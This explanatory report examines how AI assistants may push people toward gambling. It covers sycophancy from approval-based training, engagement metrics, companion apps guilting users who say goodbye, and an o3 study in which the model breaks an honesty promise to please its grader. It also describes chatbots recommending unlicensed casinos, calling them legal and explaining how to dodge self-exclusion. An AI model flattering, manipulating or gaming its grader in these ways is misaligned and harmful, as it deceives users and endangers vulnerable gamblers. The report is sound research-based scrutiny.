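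Williams and colleagues found similar harms in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All of these models are small and old by current standards, and newer safety training may be more effective.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

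The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It said the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the model because the users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The company had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release decision was unlikely to catch an error made in training.

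This episode supports part of what Williams and colleagues found, since ratings from real people seem to have made a widely used assistant too agreeable. It is weaker evidence for their other findings. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed, and it did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was also obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days, whereas the problem could last much longer if an assistant flattered only one user in fifty.

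### What companies measure

OpenAI has said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Its account of the GPT-4o update neither contradicts nor confirms this. When it tests a new model on a small group of users, it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", an undefined term that could include the length of chats or the number of return visits. A company could also leave time spent out of training and still pick the version that people use most. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

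Meta is more open about pursuing engagement. Nie and colleagues write that the models behind its AI characters are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Meta compared each new model with the current one for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured how regularly people engaged (breadth) and how much they engaged if they did so at all (depth). Seven of the eight models it released between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025 improved engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

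Meta trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help select training examples. The main training reward came from paid reviewers, because Meta found user behaviour too noisy.

One version of Meta's model fitted its reward model too closely. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats any figure above 65 per cent as a warning. This check protects engagement more than users, since a model that kept people chatting by flattering them could pass it.

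The share of replies that Meta's software judged preachy fell from about 25 per cent to under 18 per cent over 15 versions. Most users probably welcomed the change, but a suggestion to stop betting for the night can sound preachy, so this kind of training might also remove good advice. Meta ran separate safety checks. The characters are mainly for entertainment and social chat, so Meta's account does not establish how it trains its general assistant, Meta AI.

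### Models that side with their grader

Choosing a better measure may not be enough if a model learns to pursue whatever earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the automated process that scores replies, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

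The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that further training made the model much more responsive to its grader. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend overall, though its strength varied between tests.

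These experiments covered coding and honesty and involved no users to please. The model that the public used had gone through safety training. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may reason about graders in some kinds of task but not others. If this tendency carried over to ordinary chat, an assistant might be honest with bettors only where its training had rewarded honesty.

### Companion apps and the user who says goodbye

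Some apps try more openly to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app's character and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and read the replies.

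The share of replies in which the characters tried to manipulate the user into staying was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted that the user would miss out on something by leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It is impossible to tell from the audit whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

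De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of the replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

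| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

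The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. This fits the theory that an impulse can keep people on a platform after they would rather stop.

The hint kept people longest, and it did not make them significantly more likely to say they would leave the app or complain about it. A company that worried only about its reputation would therefore have little reason to stop using it. The hint also worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

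These effects lasted a minute or two among paid participants. The study by De Freitas and colleagues didn't track whether anyone came back the next day, and it didn't test gambling. But a betting assistant could easily use the same tactic, replying to "I'm done for tonight" with a hint about the late match, and an extra minute and a half is long enough to place several bets.

### Flattery and retention in general assistants

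*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models for manipulative habits, using 660 prompts meant to provoke such habits and other models to judge the replies. It found that the models tried to foster a sense of friendship in 77 per cent of the relevant replies, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. The study's label for this behaviour, "user retention", is misleading because the study did not measure whether anyone stayed longer.

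Brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products, appeared in 29 per cent of the relevant replies. It reached 64 per cent for GPT-4 but was 1 per cent for Mistral 7B. Models can evidently favour a product without a sponsor's instruction in the prompt, but these prompts invited the behaviour and the models are now old.

Newer models do better on a related test. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including several released in September 2026, on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. It checked the replies for nine faults, including flattery, deference to mistaken beliefs, and engagement hooks, which are attempts to prolong a chat or bring the user back that go beyond what the user asked for. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8 per cent of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6 per cent. Grok 3, released 19 months before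 Grok 4.7, failed 67.3 per cent.

Overall scores are a poor guide to how a model would treat a bettor. Across the 26 models, rates of flattery and deference were only moderately related. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of deference, probably the most relevant fault when someone has false confidence in a bet. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rates of flattery and engagement hooks.

The failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already caused older models to fail. They also ran the models without a system prompt, so a finished product might behave differently. The verdicts on engagement hooks were the least stable. When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, 14 of 36 verdicts on hooks changed, compared with 4 of 36 on flattery.

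Models also did worse in conversations of two to five turns, where Grok 4.7 failed 20.1 per cent of checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0 per cent. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counted one bad reply anywhere in a conversation as a failure. Even five turns is very short compared with months of nightly chats about betting.

### Heavy use and compulsive use

Some people use chatbots so much that researchers describe it as addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes escapist role-play, attachment to a simulated companion, and endless pursuit of information. It argues that emotional reliance keeps people on an app, which deepens the reliance. This is a plausible account of how a habit forms, but classifying cases can't establish what caused them.

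*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice, and 439 answered both times. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start also tended to do so later. A difference of one standard deviation in the first survey predicted a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in the second. Sustained companionship also predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. But this pattern could also arise because people who are already lonely or unhappy turn to chatbots more. Heavy use in both surveys also does not establish compulsive use, which would involve signs such as repeated failed attempts to cut down.

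*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up.

The goodbye experiment is better evidence of cause because it randomly assigned the replies people saw, but it only measured behavior over minutes. It is reasonable to conclude that chatbot design can delay someone's exit, but it is still uncertain whether it can create a lasting compulsion. Even if it can, that would not mean that chatbots lead people to gamble. More likely, people who talk to an assistant every night give it more chances to comment on their betting.

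### Approval and the bettor

Training an assistant on user approval works especially badly for betting, because users usually rate a reply before they know the result of the bet. Suppose someone who has lost £300 asks whether to double their stake and win it back. Encouragement feels good immediately, so they may give it a thumbs-up, which stays in the data even if the bet loses. They may give a thumbs-down to a reply that advises stopping, even though it might save them hundreds of pounds.

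No published study appears to have trained a model on ratings from real bettors. Such a study would be ethically difficult because it would risk causing the harm it was meant to measure. The closest test so far seems to be the simulated gambling conversations in Williams and colleagues' study.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models place bets themselves. Five of the six models used loss-chasing language more often when they could choose their own stakes. Some set a goal of recovering their losses and then raised their stakes sharply. This suggests that models can readily produce loss-chasing reasoning, but not that they would recommend it to users.

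Waiting for a bet's result before asking for a rating would be of limited help. If a company keeps 5 per cent of stakes on average, a bet that pays double the stake wins 47.5 per cent of the time, so nearly half of the users whom an assistant had encouraged to place one would have just won when they rated it. Ratings over several months would be more informative because losses would have had time to build up, but the people who had lost most might have stopped answering.

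## Tests of public chatbots with questions about gambling

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers had instructed or trained themselves. Journalists, a Dutch industry body and researchers at Princeton have put gambling questions to the public versions of AI assistants. The assistants often named unlicensed casinos or sent people to betting exchanges, and some falsely said the sites were legal. None of these tests found evidence that a betting company had paid for these answers.

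### Casino recommendations in ten European countries

The test that covered the most countries was by Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes how the group's reporters spent two weeks questioning seven chatbots in ten countries, using the national-language versions. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. In three quarters of their replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites that had no licence in Europe. Investigate Europe published the results in March 2026 with the Guardian and other newspapers.

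The reporters' prompts included requests for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts, casinos outside national self-exclusion schemes, and casinos that did not check identity. According to the website AlienWP, each chatbot answered 30 prompts. Meta AI recommended an unlicensed casino in 27 of its replies, Gemini in 26 and ChatGPT in 22. AlienWP is a secondary source, but its figures are consistent. Thirty prompts across ten countries is three per country, so seven chatbots would give the 21 replies that it reports for individual countries.

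If the three prompts matched the three kinds of request, two of them were leading. Licensed companies in Britain and Germany have to take part in the national self-exclusion scheme, so a chatbot that agrees to name casinos outside it can offer almost only unlicensed ones. Those two prompts would account for 140 of the 210 replies. Even if all 140 named unlicensed sites, about 18 of the 70 replies to the bonus question must also have named them for the total to reach three quarters. The number was probably higher, because Claude often avoided naming unlicensed sites.

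An ordinary gambler might ask the bonus question, and some of the answers were poor. In Greece, ChatGPT promoted ten casinos with "remarkable features", all of which were on the regulator's blacklist. Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria.

AlienWP's results also varied by country, with 18 recommendations of unlicensed casinos out of 21 in both France and Poland, and 14 in Britain. France and Poland have long kept private online casinos out of the legal market, so a chatbot has few or no legal ones to name. Britain has many licensed casinos, and all 14 recommendations there could have come from the two leading prompts.

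Many replies read like advertising. Meta AI called casinos without identity checks the "Holy Grail!", and Gemini told a German user that casinos outside the self-exclusion scheme "offer more freedom". In Austria, Gemini claimed that customers had used casinos without local licences "for years without any problems". Some replies described how to get around identity checks, self-exclusion or national restrictions. These safeguards matter for teenagers as well as for adults with a gambling problem. Peigné and Portocarrero cite a European survey in which almost a quarter of students aged 15 to 16 had gambled for money in the past year.

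All seven chatbots, including Claude, recommended sites when the reporters asked for casinos not covered by GamStop, the British self-exclusion scheme. This is the most worrying result in the test, because the request probably comes from someone who has blocked themselves from licensed gambling and now wants to get back in. A few people may ask only to avoid paperwork, but a chatbot can recognize the request as a warning sign without knowing the user's history.

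OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused the requests and provided "factual information and lawful alternatives". That is hard to reconcile with the Greek list, although OpenAI and the reporters may partly disagree about what counts as a recommendation. When ChatGPT listed casinos outside GamStop, it warned that players must do their own safety checks. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos that don't require identity checks but said it did not encourage their use. Such warnings might help someone worried about fraud, but they do little for a person who has self-excluded, because an honest casino would also be dangerous to them.

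Microsoft said that Copilot draws on various websites, encourages users to review the sources and has several layers of protection. Meta, X, Mistral, Anthropic and Google did not respond.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public list of AI incidents, treats the British findings as harm that has already happened, but an AI system wrote that assessment, which appears in *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards*. Reporters asked the questions, and Peigné and Portocarrero's article does not identify any gambler who lost money by following a chatbot's advice.

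### Unlicensed casinos presented as legal

Keurmerk Verantwoorde Affiliates (KVA), a Dutch organisation that awards a quality mark to websites that advertise online gambling, published a similar test at the end of September 2026. Evans (2026), in *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved*, reports that the firm XY Legal Solutions carried it out in August and September. The test covered the seven chatbots in Investigate Europe's test plus Google AI Mode, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek.

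KVA asked each assistant three sets of three questions in Dutch. Noeken (2026) quotes some of them in *Onderzoek KVA*. In the neutral set, KVA asked for the best online casinos in the Netherlands, then for a top 50, and then which international gambling sites were popular there. In the leading set, it asked for casinos outside Cruks, the national self-exclusion register, and pressed for names. In the last set, it presented the request as research. KVA checked every company the assistants named against the public licence register of the Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (KSA).

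All ten assistants named at least one unlicensed company, and eight did so in reply to neutral or leading questions. ChatGPT did so in all three sets of questions, according to *Ai‑aanbieders verspreiden valse informatie over illegale goksites* (van der Beek, 2026). The table shows other results from *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026).

| Result | Assistants |
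|---|---|
| Named an unlicensed company after one question | Le Chat, Google AI Mode, DeepSeek, Grok |
| Refused two research questions, then gave names on the third | Grok, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI, Gemini |
| Implied that unlicensed companies were legal or approved | Copilot, Le Chat, Gemini |

A refusal that lasts only two messages is little protection against a determined user. It also makes testing harder, because a researcher who asks the research question only once would record Claude and Meta AI as having handled it safely.

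Copilot made the worst mistake by listing 50 "legal casinos", some of them unlicensed, and saying that every company on the list was connected to Cruks. Someone who had joined Cruks could reasonably conclude that any casino on the list would turn them away, but nothing would stop them from gambling at the unlicensed ones. A new player who wanted a safe casino could also end up on an unlicensed site, and would have less reason to check whether a casino was licensed after reading that the list was legal.

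The neutral questions were somewhat leading. Roughly 30 companies have held Dutch licences for online gambling in recent years, so an accurate top 50 may have been impossible without counting several brands from the same company. A good assistant would have given a shorter list. The question about international sites also encouraged chatbots to name foreign sites. The assurances that the sites were legal are harder to excuse, since the questions did not require them.

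KVA describes its sample as indicative, because assistants give different answers at different times and change with each update. Nine questions can show that an assistant sometimes names unlicensed casinos, but are too few to estimate how often. KVA also has an interest in the result. Its members earn commission by sending players to licensed casinos, so they lose business when people ask an assistant instead or go to an unlicensed site. The firm that ran the test, XY Legal Solutions, also set up KVA, according to Focus Gaming News' *Study warns unlicensed gambling operators share personal data*. However, the central finding is fairly easy to check, because anyone can look up a company in the regulator's register.

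Unlicensed gambling sites pose risks beyond the lack of a self-exclusion check. Focus Gaming News describes another KVA study, in which researchers opened accounts at six such sites and found that some of the sites shared players' personal data with third parties. Unlicensed casinos may also refuse to pay winnings, leaving customers with no local regulator to turn to.

### Election bets in Texas

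The European tests mostly involved companies that clearly had no licence. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) examines a case where the law is disputed. Betting on the result of an election is a misdemeanour in Texas, but prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket offer contracts on election results. Traders had staked more than $50 million on the state's Senate race on Kalshi alone.

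The two Princeton researchers told each chatbot that they lived in Austin and wanted to put $100 on the Senate race. They asked for the current odds and where to place the bet, without naming a platform. Using free accounts, they did this ten times with each of five chatbots: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Perplexity's free model. They turned off memory, cleared their cookies before each conversation and classified every reply by hand.

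In 48 of the 50 trials, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market. In 37, it presented the market as a legal way to bet, sometimes with a caveat that the law was unsettled. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether betting on elections was legal in Texas, the chatbots always mentioned the state's ban, but fewer than half of the replies to the betting request did. When the researchers then asked about restrictions, the chatbots discussed the legal dispute but generally still endorsed the markets they had suggested.

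Asking a model about a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will apply the rule. A deployer could ask its assistant whether people on a self-exclusion register should gamble and get a good answer, but learn very little about how the assistant would respond if one of those people asked it to recommend a casino.

The user in Prem and Kshirsagar's test had already decided to bet and wanted to know where, so the test does not show that a chatbot would talk anyone into betting. It is also unclear whether sending the user to Kalshi was an error. Federal regulators claim exclusive authority over prediction markets, and if the courts agree, the Texas ban may not apply to those markets. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled that sports contracts fall outside federal law because they are not linked to an economic consequence. The Third Circuit has taken a different position.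 An election can easily have economic consequences, so the Sixth Circuit's reasoning may not extend to the election contracts in this test. Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the ban should count as in force until a court rules otherwise.

A second Texas law forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit a crime. Prem and Kshirsagar do not try to settle whether the chatbots' answers broke it. A deployer that never told its model to promote betting could argue that it had no such aim and the model was only answering a question. The argument would be weaker for a deployer that had built live odds and links into its product, knew the product was sending Texans to them, and did nothing. Even then, a court might decide that the deployer's knowledge of this result did not prove it was aiming for it.

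The best evidence of intent would be a contract to pay the deployer for new traders, or a system prompt with an instruction to recommend a particular exchange. A law that requires intent may be easier to apply to paid promotion than to unpaid promotion, even if the user reads the same words in both cases.

Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships that put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. Prem and Kshirsagar list no such partnership for Anthropic. Yet the assistants sent the user to a market in 48 of the 50 trials, so Claude must have done so in at least eight of its ten. A data partnership may make a referral more likely, but assistants also refer users to markets without one.

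### Betting advice after a user mentions a gambling problem

In September 2025 a journalist at CNET, a technology news site, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for sports betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave the advice without acknowledging the mention of a gambling problem, according to Freeman News' *CNET* (2025), a summary from the business school at Tulane University.

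CNET's experiment was informal and tested two chatbots whose models are now more than a year old. It is still closer to the situation of a gambler in trouble than the casino tests are, because the user gave the assistant a reason for caution. The journalist also asked only for ordinary betting advice and did not mention unlicensed sites or self-exclusion.

Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane, suggested to CNET that the models had probably weighed the first request for betting advice more heavily than the question about problem gambling. The repeated betting language, in He's words, was "diluting the safety keyword". A language model uses a mechanism called attention, which scores each earlier piece of text for its relevance to what the model is about to write. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

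weight of piece i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all pieces

Suppose a conversation contains one remark about a gambling problem and one passage about betting, and both get the same score. Each then has a weight of 50 per cent. If there are ten betting passages with that score, the remark's weight falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. But if the model has learned to score the remark 3 points higher than each passage, the remark's weight is e³/(e³ + 10), or about 67 per cent. This example is simplified, since real models perform many such calculations in parallel and in sequence, but it shows how betting passages could dilute the remark and how a developer could counteract this through training.

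He's explanation is plausible, but CNET did not examine the models' internal workings. If it is right, an assistant should be more careful when the user mentions a gambling problem first, with less talk of betting around it. It should also become less careful over a long conversation, in which a single admission may be followed by hundreds of messages about football. Alternatively, the chatbots may have treated the question as a general one and not connected it with the user.

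The Texas results suggest that dilution by earlier betting talk does not fully explain why chatbots omit legal warnings. Prem and Kshirsagar made their betting request in the first message of a new conversation, and the chatbots still left out the warning more often than not. Perhaps assistants tend to answer the question and omit reasons against betting unless the user asks for them.

Everything-PR, a marketing website, observed in June 2026 that all five assistants it followed gave some advice about safer gambling, but that the triggers, prominence and suggested resources varied a lot. A list of tips that encourages the user to bet could still pass a simple check for safety messages if it ends with a helpline number. Judging whether a reply would help someone with a gambling problem requires reading the whole conversation, and the reader should preferably be someone who treats the disorder.

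### Why assistants repeat casino marketing

The casino recommendations most likely come from the web. Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, told Peigné and Portocarrero that illegal gambling companies flood the internet with promotional pages to capture search results. He argues that models which take in these pages learn the marketing language of illegal gambling.

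There is a lot of money behind these pages. Yield Sec, a market intelligence firm, estimates that illegal online gambling brought in more than €80 billion in the European Union in 2024, or 71 per cent of the online market, though estimates of illegal markets are always rough. Investigate Europe's *Shady bets* (2025) reports that some blacklisted casinos get millions of visits a month. Investigate Europe's *Social media influencers steer millions of Europeans to unlicensed gambling websites* found evidence that people who stream themselves gambling could be earning a share of their followers' losses, as ordinary affiliates with revenue-share contracts do.

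*Onderzoek SIDN legt duizenden .nl-domeinen rond illegaal gokken bloot* (Op de Woerd, 2026) reports that SIDN, which manages Dutch internet addresses ending in .nl, examined 100,000 sites and found 112 illegal gambling sites. SIDN took 1,800 gambling-related addresses offline. If those included the 112 gambling sites and most of the rest were promotional, promotional sites outnumbered gambling sites by about 15 to 1.

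Some promoters take over abandoned web addresses, which are useful because other websites may still link to them and search engines tend to treat such links as a sign of trust. Noeken (2026) reports in *KVA* that the old web address of Amare, a closed primary school in Driehuis, now promotes illegal casinos. Dutch members of parliament have asked the government about converted websites and about pages that advertise the best casinos outside Cruks (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The Kansspelautoriteit (2026) has also investigated parties that advertise unlicensed gambling.

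An assistant may have learned casino names and sales phrases from these pages in training, or it may retrieve the pages while answering. Microsoft said that Copilot uses information from various websites, which suggests retrieval in that case. A Gemini reply in Poland also suggests retrieval, because it called casinos without verification "a popular trend in 2026" only weeks into the year. A model trained earlier is unlikely to have known about such a trend, though it might have added the date to an old sales phrase. Running the same prompts with web search on and off would help to distinguish the two causes.

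Repetition makes the problem worse because an assistant that finds ten pages praising the same casino may treat their agreement as evidence, even if one affiliate wrote all ten. The regulator's register lists each licensed company once, without promoting it. Because the register doesn't compare bonuses, a search for the most generous one may never retrieve it.

Marketers have noticed that assistants can bring in customers. Everything-PR tracks which assistants name betting companies and found that Perplexity did so most readily, followed by ChatGPT, while Claude was more cautious. This does not prove that casino affiliates write pages especially for assistants. They may not need to, because an assistant that uses a search engine will tend to find the pages they have already written to rank highly in search.

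*KVA flags Google search autocomplete link to illegal online casinos* (Wong, 2026) reports a warning from KVA that Google's automatic search suggestions also steer Dutch consumers to illegal casinos. Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament, told Peigné and Portocarrero that chatbots can become "supercharged search engines" without the established safeguards of traditional search. Neither Investigate Europe's count nor KVA's compares the chatbots with a search engine given the same questions, so the tests do not establish how much an assistant adds to the risk. One difference is that an assistant can itself recommend a casino and call it legal, while a search engine shows a page of competing links.

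### Payment and ordinary use

Investigate Europe's article says that chatbot platforms were "advertising" unregulated casinos, which suggests payment, but the investigation reports none. The pattern better fits unpaid promotion, in which an affiliate may earn a commission but the deployer earns nothing. Assistants from many competing companies, including Claude, which carries no adverts, named unlicensed casinos. ChatGPT was already naming them in March, but Noeken (2026), in *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT's adverts reached the Netherlands only in late August and excluded gambling. The testers saw only the answers, so a secret deal remains possible.

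The tests also don't measure ordinary use. The three-quarters figure in Investigate Europe's study is a share of replies to prompts that reporters chose, and most people never ask an assistant for a casino without identity checks. Only the deployers know how many do. Even a small number could matter, because people trying to get round self-exclusion are among those whom gambling could harm most. The Dutch government makes a similar point about illegal gambling as a whole in the Tweede Kamer document, which says that a limited share of players use unlicensed sites but that they lose a lot of money there.

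## Studies of how gambling advertising and bonuses affect bettors

An assistant that names a casino does harm only if someone acts on the answer. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens, but researchers have studied how bettors respond to ordinary betting adverts, text messages and bonuses. In the most useful studies, researchers choose at random who gets the marketing. Without random assignment, a link between marketing and heavy betting may only mean that betting companies send more offers to their keenest customers.

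### Bettors who opted out of direct messages

The best-known experiment comes from Australia. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) recruited people who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving direct marketing. They asked a randomly chosen group to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and calls from every betting company they had an account with, and to send proof. The others carried on as usual. For 14 days in August 2023, both groups reported their betting every 48 hours.

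The final sample was 227 people, about half of whom scored 3 or more on the PGSI questionnaire, which indicates at least a moderate risk of problem gambling. The study measured harm with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had felt distressed about their betting.

| Average per person | Kept getting messages | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets in two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
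| Money staked in two weeks (Australian dollars) | $185.50 | $113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

The $72 difference is in the amount staked, not the amount lost. If betting companies keep 10 per cent of stakes, it means losing about $7 less in a fortnight, or nearly $190 less in a year if the effect lasts. The averages also appear to leave out the highest and lowest tenth of answers, so they are a poor guide to the few customers who lose the most.

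The main weakness is that only one group lost many of its members. The researchers assigned at least 247 people to opt out, but excluded 151 of them for not sending proof. The 96 who remained had been organised enough to contact every company and forward the confirmations, which nobody in the other group had to do. People with many betting accounts would have found this harder, and they probably bet more.

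By a rough calculation, the exclusions alone would produce the whole difference in staking if people who fail to send proof normally stake about twice as much as people who send it. To produce the difference in harm, those people would need to report more than four times as many harms. The two groups had similar PGSI scores and betting frequency at the start, which makes such large gaps unlikely, but a smaller gap could still have inflated the results. Comparing everyone assigned to opt out with everyone assigned to carry on would have avoided the problem.

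Rockloff and colleagues call their study exploratory because they did not register their analysis in advance. Participants knew whether they had opted out, and some may have treated opting out as a cue to take a break. They also reported their own betting, and only on sports and races, so the study would have missed any money they moved to slots or casino games. The gap between the groups in the number of bets narrowed over the fortnight, but the gaps in staking and harm did not clearly narrow.

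Some of these problems could also make the effect look smaller than it is. People in the opt-out group may have forgotten to opt out on one of their accounts or kept getting messages from affiliates, which would make the groups more alike. The experiment is good evidence that direct messages make existing customers bet more, but the true effect may well be smaller than the published percentages.

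### Free bets and bonuses

Experiments with inducements have fewer problems with dropouts, but their settings are more artificial. In *Effects of inducements on sports gambling and decision-errors*, Ó Ceallagh, Timmons and colleagues (2025) gave 622 men under 40 money to place up to six realistic bets on the Euro 2024 football championship. In one part of the experiment, a random group saw free bets and moneyback guarantees with some bets, while the others saw equivalent bets without offers. Unspent money and winnings became entries in a raffle for a €100 voucher.

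Both groups staked similar amounts on the first bet, before any offers appeared. After receiving a free bet, the first group staked more on every later bet. Overall, the offers increased spending by over 10 per cent and nearly halved the number of people who chose not to bet. The moneyback offer had the strongest effect.

The researchers also included some bets with odds so poor that they were a bad choice even with the offer. Fewer than 10 per cent of participants picked these bets without an inducement, and three times as many picked them with one. Offers can therefore lead people to choose worse bets as well as to bet more. The journal version of *Effects of inducements on sports gambling and decision-errors* was pre-registered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis beforehand. But participants had only a small chance of winning a voucher, which is a weak substitute for risking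 their own wages.

Most participants bet regularly, yet many did not know that a winning free bet usually pays only the winnings and keeps back the stake. The value of a free bet therefore depends on the odds:

value = stake × (1 − m) × (d − 1)/d

Here, d is the amount an ordinary winning bet returns for each £1 staked, and m is the share of stakes the company keeps on average. If m is 5 per cent, a £10 free bet is worth £3.17 on a favourite that returns £1.50 per £1, £6.33 on a team that returns £3, and £8.64 on an outsider that returns £11. A bettor therefore gets the most from the offer by backing the outsider, which loses far more often. If they then bet their own money the same way, they will have picked up a riskier habit.

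Some evidence suggests that inducements shift bettors towards riskier bets. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian experiment in which 299 bettors watched simulated sports and chose longer odds when they had an inducement. Only a cash rebate had a clear effect on its own.

*Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions* (Challet-Bouju, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2020) tested bonuses in France on people gambling with their own money. The researchers invited 171 regular online gamblers to a research centre, where each logged into their usual account and played for up to three hours. Midway through, some received an unexpected bonus of €10, €50, €100 or €200.

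People without a bonus wagered €17 on average, while the four bonus groups averaged between €33 and €41. The increase was statistically significant only for the €100 and €200 bonuses, partly because each bonus group had only about 30 people. Bonuses had no clear effect on how long people played. Those who got €200 felt less in control of their gambling, and one participant reported wagering as much in a single session as in a usual month.

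The size of the bonus made little difference. People who received €200 wagered only about €7 more than people who received €10. A small offer may therefore have much of the effect of a large one, although the groups were too small to be sure. The French bonus was also simpler than real ones, which often require customers to stake a certain amount before withdrawing anything. Such a condition would probably increase betting further. The researchers limited each person to four times their usual wager per session, which may have held down the highest totals.

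### The World Cup on two television channels

The 2022 men's football World Cup gave researchers a chance to test television gambling adverts outside the laboratory. ITV, a British commercial channel, showed between four and six gambling adverts around each match, while the BBC showed none. The two broadcasters had divided the matches between them, so fans could not choose which channel to watch a particular match on.

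McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of television advertising on gambling behaviour*, followed 365 men in England aged 18 to 45 through 48 group-stage football matches. The men often bet on football, placing about ten bets a week on average. Each day they checked their betting accounts and reported the previous day's bets. They placed more bets around matches on ITV, which carries advertising, than around matches on the BBC, which does not. The increase was 16 to 24 per cent, depending on how much time before and after the match the researchers counted. The men were also 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to bet at all around ITV matches.

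British broadcasters already keep betting adverts out of matches and the five minutes before and after them. Most of the adverts ran during the pre-match coverage, and betting still rose.

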